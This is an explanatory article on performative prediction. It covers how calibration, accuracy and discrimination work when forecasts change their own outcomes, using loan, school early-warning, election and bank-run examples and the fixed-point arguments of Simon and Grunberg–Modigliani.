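# Calibrated forecasts that influence the outcomes they forecast

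## Calibration, and what changes when a forecast affects its outcome

A probabilistic forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 0.3 chance of rain tomorrow or a 0.1 chance that a patient has a heart attack within ten years. A basic standard for such forecasts is calibration, which requires that, among the cases given probability p, the event happens a fraction p of the time. This standard is easiest to apply when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as with the weather. Forecasts about people often do affect the outcome. A published chance that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, and a pupil whom a school's software marks as likely to drop out may get a tutor. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named such forecasts performative, meaning that issuing them causally changes the probability of what they forecast. *Dissecting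 Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", carries out an act instead of describing one. Economists have long asked whether a performative forecast can still be calibrated, and computer scientists have recently taken up the question.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

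Take a forecaster who issued rain forecasts for 100 days and used only three numbers.

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |
| All days | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |

In every row the share of rainy days equals the forecast, so the forecaster is calibrated. In symbols, with y = 1 when the event happens, the condition is Pr[y = 1 | forecast = p] = p for each p in use, which is the definition in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). Real records never match the forecasts this exactly, because the shares vary by chance. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. It also describes a weaker condition, which requires only that the average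 forecast equal the overall event rate, and a stronger one, which requires the forecast to be right for every combination of patient characteristics and which the paper calls utopian.

Suppose a rival forecaster knows only that it rains on 30 days in 100, and forecasts 0.3 every day. This forecaster's table has one row, showing 100 days at 0.3 and rain on 30 of them, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who always gives the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) is calibrated without knowing anything about individual cases, so forecasters need other measures besides calibration.

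The Brier score measures accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all cases, so lower is better. Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank cases with the event above cases without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots a model's hits against its false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). An AUC of 0.5 means no ability to discriminate, and 1 means a perfect ranking.

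The Brier score mixes calibration with something close to discrimination, and a short derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) pulls the two apart. Among the cases with forecast p, let the event happen with frequency q. The average squared error there is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaging over all the forecasts in use, with b for the base rate, gives

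Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b).

Miscalibration is the average of (p − q)². Resolution is the average of (q − b)², which measures how far the groups' event rates spread around the base rate. The last term depends only on the event. The next table applies this to the calibrated forecaster, the rival who always forecasts 0.3, and someone who copies the calibrated forecasts but halves each one.

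| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.05, 0.15 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The halved forecasts are badly miscalibrated, yet they have a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated base rate because they still separate wet days from dry ones. Halving every forecast leaves their ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The Brier score also depends on how common the event is. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.25 when the event happens half the time, but about 0.01 when it happens once in a hundred cases. A forecaster who knows nothing about individual cases can therefore get a very low score.

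In medicine, a model that ranks patients well can still lead to overtreatment if it overestimates their risk. Van Calster and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that an external study had tested on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. If treatment were offered above a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

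### The assumption that the forecast leaves the outcome alone

In the expression (p − q)² + q(1 − q), the frequency q is fixed while the forecaster chooses p. Ordinary calibration likewise assumes that the probability of the outcome does not depend on the forecast. Machine learning inherited this assumption. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), notes that the standard formulation treats the process that generates the data as "impervious to any model's predictions". A forecast that nobody sees satisfies the assumption, whatever its subject. Once somebody reads the forecast and can act on it, the assumption can fail in at least three ways.

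A forecast can affect its outcome when a decision-maker acts on it. Wisconsin's education department has run a Dropout Early Warning System since 2012, which estimates each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, for pupils in grades 5 to 8. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, report that school counsellors mainly use the scores to sort new pupils as they enter ninth grade, and that the department recommends looking first at those in the high-risk group. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting pupils' grades does not improve them unless an action such as tutoring or financial support follows. If a pupil receives such help and it works, their chance of graduating on time is no longer the one the system estimated.

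The public may also react to a forecast directly, without an official acting on it first. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events at prices that readers take as probabilities, now supply live odds to news coverage and social media. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) described the US midterms as the first major American elections since such markets became mainstream. Lee (2026), in *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters*, reports that a survey supported by the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, found that the odds shift voters' views of which candidates are electable. The survey leaves open whether those shifts change votes. A forecast can affect a bank more directly. If enough depositors read that the bank has a 0.4 chance of failing, their withdrawals can bring it closer to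 failure.

An institution may also use the forecast to ration something scarce. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the common rule, which is to treat everyone whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold set by the budget. Health systems fill places in care programmes for high-risk patients this way, and many American cities have used a vulnerability score to decide who gets housing support. With rationing, a forecast about one person can change someone else's outcome, which doesn't happen with individual tutoring, at least in theory. When one patient's predicted risk rises above the threshold, another may lose a place.

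### The response function and its fixed point

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that predicts each loan applicant's risk of default. Applicants with a high predicted risk may pay more interest, and higher interest makes default more likely. Some invented numbers turn this into an example that is easy to compute. Before the bank used forecasts, every applicant paid the standard rate and 20% defaulted. Now the bank adds a surcharge that grows with the forecast p, and the true probability of default becomes

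g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

The response function g gives the true probability g(p) of the event when the published forecast is p. An analyst who studies the old records will find a default rate of 20% and forecast 0.2. The resulting surcharge raises the default rate to g(0.2) = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so about 300 of 1,000 borrowers with that forecast default instead of 200. Raising the forecast to 0.3 does not fix the error, because the surcharge also rises and the default rate becomes 0.35.

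| Forecast p | True probability g(p) | Gap g(p) − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Only a forecast of 0.4 comes true at its stated rate once its own effect is counted. It is the fixed point of g, the value of p for which g(p) = p. Setting p = 0.2 + 0.5p gives 0.5p = 0.2, so p = 0.4. Other response functions may have several fixed points, and in the 1950s economists worked out conditions that guarantee at least one.

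The example specifies g, but in practice the bank doesn't know this function. A bank that lends for a year with a forecast of 0.2 learns that g(0.2) is about 0.3, but not what would happen at a forecast of 0.4.

It also simplifies how people respond. All applicants share one response function, whereas in general the response depends on a person's features (the facts on which the forecast rests), so each group of similar people has its own g. It assumes that the forecast changes the outcome but not the features, which researchers call outcome performativity. This holds for a pupil's past marks, since no tutor can change them. It holds less well for loan applicants, because some will change their payment habits to get a better score. Finally, it assumes that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a school with a limited budget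 breaks this condition, for the same reason that rationed treatment does.

### Three questions about the same forecast

People may call a forecast "good" because it matches past data, because it matches the data its own use produces, or because its use does good. In the bank's case, these criteria favor different forecasts. A forecast of 0.2 matches the old records exactly but is wrong as soon as the bank acts on it. A forecast of 0.4 is twice the historical rate but comes true when the bank uses it, and 400 borrowers in 1,000 then default, where 200 did before. The best forecast for keeping defaults low is 0, which is wrong because a fifth of the borrowers still default. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, describe this tension between forecasting outcomes accurately and steering people towards desirable ones.

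Most tests of predictive models compare their predictions with past data, which partly reflect what people did at the time. Liu and colleagues cite the term "zombie predictions" for risk scores that ignore recent reforms. For example, a model trained on records from before a court introduced services to reduce rearrest will overestimate the risk of defendants who now receive those services.

Checking a forecast against outcomes that it has influenced requires records from after its introduction. A mismatch in those records can be a good sign. Suppose a school gives tutors to pupils with a 0.5 forecast of dropping out, and only 20% of them then drop out. The forecast overstated how many would drop out, possibly because the tutoring worked.

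Judging whether the use of a forecast does good requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and Wisconsin's data allow one. Nearly 97% of the pupils the system rated low-risk graduated on time, against 70% of those it rated high-risk, so it sorts pupils well. These figures are evidence of discrimination, but they do not establish that pupils with a score of 0.8 graduate 80% of the time. To estimate the effect on graduation, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils on either side of the cut-offs between risk groups, who had almost the same score but landed in different categories. Assignment to the higher-risk category, with whatever help followed, raised the chance of on-time graduation by an estimated 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. The interval includes zero, so the assignment may have had no effect, even though the system had sorted pupils accurately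 for nearly a decade.

Other programmes have better evidence. Liu and colleagues report that data-driven advising at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. Comparing forecasts with outcomes could not have replaced this trial. The stakes are higher in medicine, where a forecast may lead doctors to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after its introduction and still leave patients worse off. They want researchers to evaluate such models by their effect on treatment decisions and patients' health.

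## Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Publishing a forecast p can change an event's probability from q₀, its value if nobody publishes the forecast, to g(p). The forecast is self-fulfilling if publication brings the probability closer to p, so that |g(p) − p| < |q₀ − p|, and self-defeating if publication moves it further away, so that |g(p) − p| > |q₀ − p|. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an everyday example of each. A platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A service that predicts light traffic on a road attracts drivers, and the road fills up.

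The same response function can produce both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts, so the labels apply to individual forecasts. In the loan example, q₀ = 0.2 and g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0.6 is self-fulfilling because it raises the default rate from 0.2 to 0.5, which is much closer to 0.6. A forecast of 0.2 is self-defeating because it would have been right if the bank had not acted on it.

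Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, note that people usually want forecasts of high risk to defeat themselves and forecasts of low risk to come true. In one of their examples, which draws on a study from Pittsburgh, a forecast of low risk defeats itself. A model gives pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of dying because doctors have always sent such patients straight to intensive care. If doctors start using the model to decide who can stay out of hospital, patients with asthma will lose that care and do worse than forecast.

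### Other meanings of "self-fulfilling"

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) used the term for a belief that starts out false and leads people to act in ways that make it true. He illustrated it with an invented bank that is solvent in 1932 but collapses because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. His main subject was racism in America. White trade unionists regarded Black workers as strikebreakers and so kept them out of their unions, which left many of them with little choice but to take strikers' jobs. Strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted them, which Merton took as evidence that exclusion had caused it. In a footnote he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy" and set it aside. Later writers gave his idea several other names, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists the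 philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among them.

Merton's definition requires a false belief at the start. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, require only a correct forecast at the end. They call every fixed point self-fulfilling. Any correct performative forecast then counts, and so does a correct forecast that has no effect. The three definitions can disagree:

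| Forecast | Probability if unpublished | Probability once published | Publication brings it closer | False belief becomes true | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loan default, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Rain, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues use another definition, calling a medical model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment. AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, so a model can meet this definition even when some of its forecasts are self-defeating. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 0.4 risk of dying and half have a 0.6 risk, and the model forecasts both correctly. Doctors then treat only the patients at 0.4. Their risk falls to 0.1, which makes the forecast of 0.4 self-defeating. But the two groups are now easier to tell apart, so the AUC rises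 from 0.60 to 0.77 and the model counts as self-fulfilling by this definition.

### How the slope of g governs behaviour

The slope of g is the change in the true probability per unit change in the forecast. In the loan example it is 0.5, so raising the forecast by 0.1 raises the default rate by 0.05. For the traffic service it is negative, since a higher forecast of congestion keeps drivers away.

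The slope matters most when a forecaster learns from results, for example by observing how often the event happens after each forecast and publishing that frequency as the next one. If the current forecast misses a fixed point by a small amount e, the next one misses it by about e times the slope. The bank forecast that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.3, then 0.35, then 0.375, halving its distance from 0.4 each time. If the slope is above 1, the error grows. If the slope is negative, the forecasts alternate above and below the fixed point, and they converge only if the slope is above −1.

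Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the slope decides between calm and panic. A newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper publishes it. At each of these fixed points, every term in the product's derivative is zero except the one that omits the zero factor. The slope at 0.1 is therefore 1 − 1.5(0.1 − 0.6)(0.1 − 0.9) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The same calculation gives 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9, so small errors shrink near 0.1 and 0.9 but grow near 0.6.

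Suppose the newspaper updates its forecast every day to match the risk that the previous day's forecast produced. The next table shows the successive forecasts for three different starting values.

| Day | Opening forecast 0.55 | Opening forecast 0.60 | Opening forecast 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

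An opening forecast slightly below 0.6 leads to calm, and one slightly above it leads to panic. By the third week the forecasts are nearly correct either way, so a correct forecast of 0.9 is no evidence that the bank was doomed. A newspaper that knew g could publish 0.1 from the start, although a scoring rule may reward it more for one fixed point than for another. The newspaper has such a choice only when its forecast strongly affects the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is only one fixed point if the slope of g stays between −1 and 1 by a fixed margin.

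Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives simple formulas for two kinds of response. In the drift model, the true probability is a weighted average of the published forecast and the unpublished probability:

g(p) = αp + (1 − α)q₀, with α between 0 and 1.

In Chan's example, people who expect high inflation buy goods before their cash loses value, and this pushes prices up. With q₀ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, a forecast of 0.6 raises the probability to 0.4. The slope is α everywhere, and if α is above zero, every forecast other than q₀ is self-fulfilling.

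In the reversion model, a confident forecast makes the event less predictable:

g(p) = 0.5ψ(p) + (1 − ψ(p))q₀, with ψ(p) = 4(p − 0.5)².

The weight ψ is 0 for a forecast of 0.5 and 1 for a forecast of 0 or 1. Chan's example is a candidate whose supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. If the candidate's chance would be 0.8 without a published forecast, publishing 0.8 lowers it to 0.69. A forecaster who keeps updating then publishes 0.69, 0.76 and 0.72, alternating above and below a fixed point near 0.73 and getting closer to it. At that point, the slope of the chance as a function of the published forecast is about −0.56. Reversion does not defeat every forecast. Publishing 0.3 for the same candidate lowers the chance from 0.8 to 0.75, which is slightly closer to the forecast.

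### Election forecasts and turnout

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, ran two experiments to test whether election forecasts keep voters at home. They focused mainly on forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning, because a small lead in votes can mean a very high chance. In the first experiment, they showed 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel a forecast for an invented Senate race, as a vote share, a chance of winning or both. A vote share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw only the 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote. People who saw only the 87% expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. But about 93% of participants said they would vote, whichever format they saw.

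In each of the second experiment's five rounds, 1,171 people could pay $1 to vote for their team, after being told that voting would raise its chance of winning. They gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. The researchers randomly chose the forecasts they saw. When the forecast was 20 points away from even odds, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points, it fell by 6.9 percentage points (3.6 to 10.2). Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

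Lower turnout can defeat a forecast only if the favourite's supporters stay at home at a higher rate than the rival's, and Westwood and colleagues found no evidence in their game that the leading and trailing teams reacted differently. Suppose a race has 510 supporters of the favourite and 490 of the rival. If 7% of each group stay at home, the favourite still wins by 474 votes to 456. If 7% of the favourite's supporters stay at home and all of the rival's vote, the favourite loses by 490 to 474. The researchers suggest that forecasts may have reduced turnout more among the favourite's supporters in the 2016 presidential election, because the websites that published such forecasts had left-leaning audiences and Democrats were especially likely to expect an easy win. That is possible, but the game did not test it.

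The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed criticism of the paper in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). The election forecaster Nate Silver objected that people in the experiment were underconfident. Participants who saw an 87% chance did put the candidate's chance at about 70%, but they also greatly overestimated the margin. Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, reported no significant effect on voting intentions in four pooled studies with 854 participants. A co-author of the paper replied that saying one will vote takes no effort, and that a survey can't detect much when 93% say they will. Gelman considered Urminsky and Shen's estimate too noisy to settle anything, and did not know whether forecasts could swing an election.

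Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. Exit polls are much more conclusive than forecasts, so the effect of a forecast is probably smaller. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) reports a field experiment during the 2010 US elections for governor that measured voters' beliefs about the closeness of the race before and after showing them different polls. Westwood and colleagues cite this work among studies that sent postcards about closeness and found no effect on turnout, but note that nobody could check whether voters had read the cards.

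### Prediction markets as focal points

Market odds could also affect an election through donors, party officials and journalists. In *Price as Focal Point* (April 2026), Nechepurenko argues that a public price can become a focal point, a number that people coordinate around because they expect others to do so. If a candidate's price falls, donors may hold back money, which weakens the candidate and makes the lower price more accurate. But a high price may make supporters complacent or alarm the other side. The direction of the effect depends on who reacts most strongly, and Nechepurenko accepts that nobody can observe that direction in advance.

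Nechepurenko's best evidence comes from finance. After an unexpectedly high inflation figure in April 2024, the market-implied probability that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day. Traders and firms acted on such probabilities, using them to reprice risk and hedge. This does not show that the probability changed the Federal Reserve's decision, and Nechepurenko does not claim that it did.

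For politics, the paper proposes an index of how likely a price move is to influence people. The index is higher when the move lasts, when trading is mostly in one direction, and when many traders take part. Nechepurenko applies it to the 2024 price of a Trump victory on Polymarket, a large prediction market. After the June debate between Biden and Trump, the price jumped by 0.11, but only 0.02 of the rise remained four hours later, and the index is about 0.15. After the July attempt to assassinate Trump, it jumped by almost the same amount and stayed there, and the index is about 0.68.

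These index values are rough because Nechepurenko had no direct figures for how concentrated the trading was, assumed a moderate level, and judged qualitatively how one-sided it was. More importantly, Nechepurenko did not check whether donors or voters reacted more strongly when the index was high, and describes the size of the effect as an open question. The index is therefore best read as a hypothesis about which price moves to study.

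### How to detect influence

Suppose a prediction market gives a candidate a 0.85 chance of winning and the candidate loses. The price may have been too high all along, or it may have been right until it made supporters complacent. Nechepurenko points out that one election is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Even a very large dataset may not be enough if the forecaster always follows the same rule.

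Suppose the bank forecasts 0.4 for every applicant with a certain set of features, and 40% of them default. These records are equally consistent with g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and with a 40% default rate whatever the bank forecasts. The two possibilities differ only at forecasts the bank never issued, so more years of the same data would improve the estimate of g(0.4) but give no information about the slope. Comparing applicants who received different forecasts doesn't help, because under a fixed rule they must also have had different features. Similarly, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call stable models echo chambers because the data such a model produces give no reason to doubt it.

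Zezulka and Genin describe how an employment office could go wrong in this way. In their example, some policymakers want to withhold training from the jobseekers at highest risk of long-term unemployment because they expect the training not to help them. Without training, these jobseekers stay unemployed, and the forecasts look accurate. Zezulka and Genin cite their earlier analysis of Swiss records, which found that training tended to work better for high-risk workers, although offices had been less likely to give them places on the most effective programmes.

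The most direct solution is to randomise the forecast. The bank could assign similar applicants at random to a forecast of 0.3 or 0.5. If 35% of the first group and 45% of the second default, the slope between those forecasts is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. To learn q₀ as well, the bank needs a third group whose applications it handles without a forecast. The bank would need about 9,400 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points at default rates near 40%. The experiment also requires the bank to issue some forecasts it believes are wrong, which is hard to justify when the stakes are high.

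Public forecasts are harder to randomise, since everyone sees the same number and each election happens once. Researchers can sometimes study the effects of an accidental error instead. On election night in 2018, the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives because its model handled partial vote counts badly. Westwood and colleagues report that Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50% and that US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. This suggests that the forecast moved markets, though traders may have misread the same partial counts themselves.

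Researchers have tested school early-warning systems by randomising whole schools. Perdomo and colleagues describe a US government trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which roughly half the schools were randomly assigned to adopt a system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but the trial found no effect on other outcomes, such as suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools reached similar conclusions. Neither trial ran long enough to provide strong evidence about graduation.

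When an institution acts on a threshold, researchers can study the influence of forecasts without changing any of them. The comparison of Wisconsin pupils on either side of a cut-off is an example of this method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. The system labels a pupil high-risk if the estimated chance of graduating on time, plus an error margin of about 0.03, is below 0.785, so a pupil with a score of 0.754 gets the label and one with 0.756 does not. Any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably an effect of the label. Perdomo and colleagues argue that a high-risk label ought to be self-defeating, because its purpose is to get the pupil help.

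Their estimate of about 5 percentage points is for the step from moderate to high risk. For the step from low to moderate, the estimate is 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The intervals are wide because the comparison can use only pupils very close to a cut-off (1,888 for the larger estimate and 2,746 for the smaller). At a lower confidence level of 75%, the interval for the larger estimate runs from 0.8 to 8.7 points, which excludes zero. This is weak evidence that the labels defeat themselves as intended. It applies only near the cut-offs, and only to the label, not to how schools respond to the score itself. Liu and colleagues add that the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what help pupils received. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the help failed or pupils never got any.

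The Wisconsin scores also show why miscalibration alone is poor evidence of influence. They consistently understate pupils' chances of graduating. For example, roughly 80% of White pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated on time. The estimated effect of a high-risk label is only about 5 points, so most of this 45-point gap is probably ordinary model error, unless the help prompted by the label works far better for pupils well below the cut-off.

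## Whether a correct public forecast must exist

In the 1920s many economists hoped to predict the course of the economy with new statistical methods. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") that this was impossible. According to *It Is "In Principle" Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), he considered economic samples too small and too mixed for statistical inference. He also made an argument that would apply even with perfect data. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise it, any economic forecast published with authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome, and this necessarily invalidates the forecast.

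If a forecaster adjusts a forecast to allow for the public's reaction, people will react to the adjusted forecast too, so it needs another adjustment, and so on without end. Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes, who is on a train to Dover with his enemy Moriarty in pursuit. Any prediction of Holmes's move gives him a reason to do something else. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station, but if Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on to Dover.

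### The replies of 1954

Two papers published in 1954 argued that public forecasts can be correct even though they change outcomes. One, by Herbert Simon, was about elections, where voters may move towards the candidate whom a forecast shows ahead (a bandwagon effect) or behind (an underdog effect). Simon considered forecasts of vote shares, so here g(p) is the share a candidate receives when the published forecast is p.

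Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and the underdog effect is strong. Near an even split, each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% costs the candidate 1.5 points:

g(p) = 0.52 − 1.5(p − 0.5).

Publishing a forecast of 0.52 reduces the candidate's share to 0.49, so the candidate loses the election. A corrected forecast of 0.49 raises the share to 0.535, and a forecast of 0.535 lowers it to about 0.47. This is Morgenstern's endless adjustment, and each correction makes the error larger. Yet a forecast of 0.508 is correct, because g(0.508) = 0.52 − 0.012 = 0.508. The forecaster can find it by solving p = g(p) instead of repeatedly correcting the forecast for the voters' reactions.

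Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied price predictions. They distinguished a private prediction, which nobody else hears, from a public one. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes their model, in which a public price forecast changes what suppliers expect, and their expectations affect the market price. In a simple version, farmers plant more wheat when they expect a higher price, so the price at harvest is $12 minus half the price they expected. Without a forecast, they expect last year's price of $6, and the price will be $9, which is the correct private prediction. If someone publishes that prediction and the farmers believe it, they plant more and the price is only $7.50. The correct public prediction is $8, because if the farmers expect $8, the price will be $12 − $4 = $8. Grunberg and Modigliani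 concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private prediction.

Their argument and Simon's rest on three premises:

1. Forecasts lie in a bounded range that includes its endpoints, such as 0 to 1.
2. Every outcome that a forecast can produce lies in the same range, so g maps the range into itself.
3. The response g is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps.

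For a forecast that consists of one number, the proof needs only the intermediate value theorem. Let h(p) = g(p) − p be the gap between outcome and forecast. At p = 0 the gap is g(0), which cannot be negative, and at p = 1 it is g(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Because h is continuous, it must equal zero for some p between 0 and 1 inclusive, and there g(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the same argument as a drawing exercise, in which any unbroken line from the left edge of a square to its right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal.

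The proof holds whether people move towards the forecast or away from it. Grunberg (1986) therefore argued in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions are self-defeating.

Probabilities and vote shares always satisfy the first two premises, but other quantities may not. If firms always raised prices by one percentage point more than the published inflation forecast, then g(p) = p + 1, which is continuous but never equals p. Excluding the endpoints from the allowed forecasts can also rule out a correct one. If g(p) = (1 + p)/2, the only correct forecast is 1, which a forecaster who refuses to call anything certain cannot give.

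### Several outcomes, and when only one forecast is correct

A forecast for three candidates is three shares that add up to 1. Applying the intermediate value theorem to each share separately doesn't work, because correcting the forecast for one candidate may change the votes of the other two. Simon therefore used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as did Grunberg and Modigliani. Under this theorem, every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself leaves at least one point where it was. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The possible forecasts for three candidates form a triangle, which is convex. A ring is not convex, and a quarter turn moves every point on it. The theorem also applies to a bank whose forecasts for different borrowers affect one another, if all the responses are continuous.

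Brouwer's theorem allows several correct forecasts, as in the bank-run example. Oesterheld and colleagues rule out more than one by limiting the slope of g. This limit comes from a theorem of Banach's, which also covers forecasts of several outcomes. It requires that changing the forecast by any amount change the outcome by at most L times as much, for some fixed L below 1. If p and r were both correct, the distance between them would equal the distance between g(p) and g(r), which is at most L times the distance between p and r. Since L is below 1, p and r must be the same. Under this condition, repeated correction also leads to the correct forecast from any starting point. The wheat market meets the condition with L = 0.5. The election doesn't, but it still has only one correct forecast, because its graph of g is a falling line, which can cross the diagonal only once.

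### When the response jumps

Continuity is the premise most open to doubt. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a government that orders social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds 1/2. Distancing always works, and without it there are always many cases. The response is therefore

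g(p) = 1 for p up to 1/2, and g(p) = 0 for p above 1/2.

Suppose a public forecast gives the probability that there will be many cases. If publishing a probability of 1/2 or less guarantees many cases, and publishing a higher one prevents them, then no forecast is correct. The true probability is 1 after any forecast of 1/2 or less and 0 after any higher forecast, so every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5.

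The forecaster can do better on average by tossing a coin each week and publishing 0.5 after heads and 0.501 after tails. Many cases follow every forecast of 0.5, and few follow every forecast of 0.501. The average forecast is 0.5005 and the average outcome is 0.5. The forecaster can make this difference as small as they like by replacing 0.501 with a number closer to 0.5, or remove it by using a very slightly biased coin.

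Perdomo interprets the 1954 guarantee as this kind of agreement between the average forecast and the average outcome. He shows that randomised forecasts can achieve it without any continuity, as long as outcomes are bounded. But in the Covid example each published number is useless to the people who read it. They see an even chance in weeks when a surge is certain and practically the same number in weeks when it is impossible, so neither number is calibrated on its own. If both are rounded to 0.5, the forecaster appears perfectly calibrated.

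Randomising helps Holmes more than it helps this forecaster. In the game theory that Morgenstern later developed with John von Neumann, Holmes should choose his station at random so that Moriarty cannot predict it. This works because Moriarty has to commit himself before he learns the choice, whereas the government acts after it has seen the published number. Boeken and colleagues instead propose publishing one forecast for each policy (many cases without distancing, few with it).

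Governments rarely follow such a strict threshold. Suppose the chance of a distancing order rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 0.45 to 1 at a forecast of 0.55. Between those points g(p) = 1 − 10(p − 0.45), and a forecast of 0.5 is correct. The gradual response restores the fixed point, but a small error in the forecast now causes a much larger change in the true probability. Publishing 0.51 by mistake would lower it from 0.5 to 0.4.

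Differences among the members of a large population can smooth its response in the same way. Some drivers will leave a road when the forecast is for light congestion, and others only when it is for severe congestion, so traffic changes gradually with the forecast. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (2018) repeats an earlier observation that identical users would all respond to the same information in the same way, which makes them hard to coordinate.

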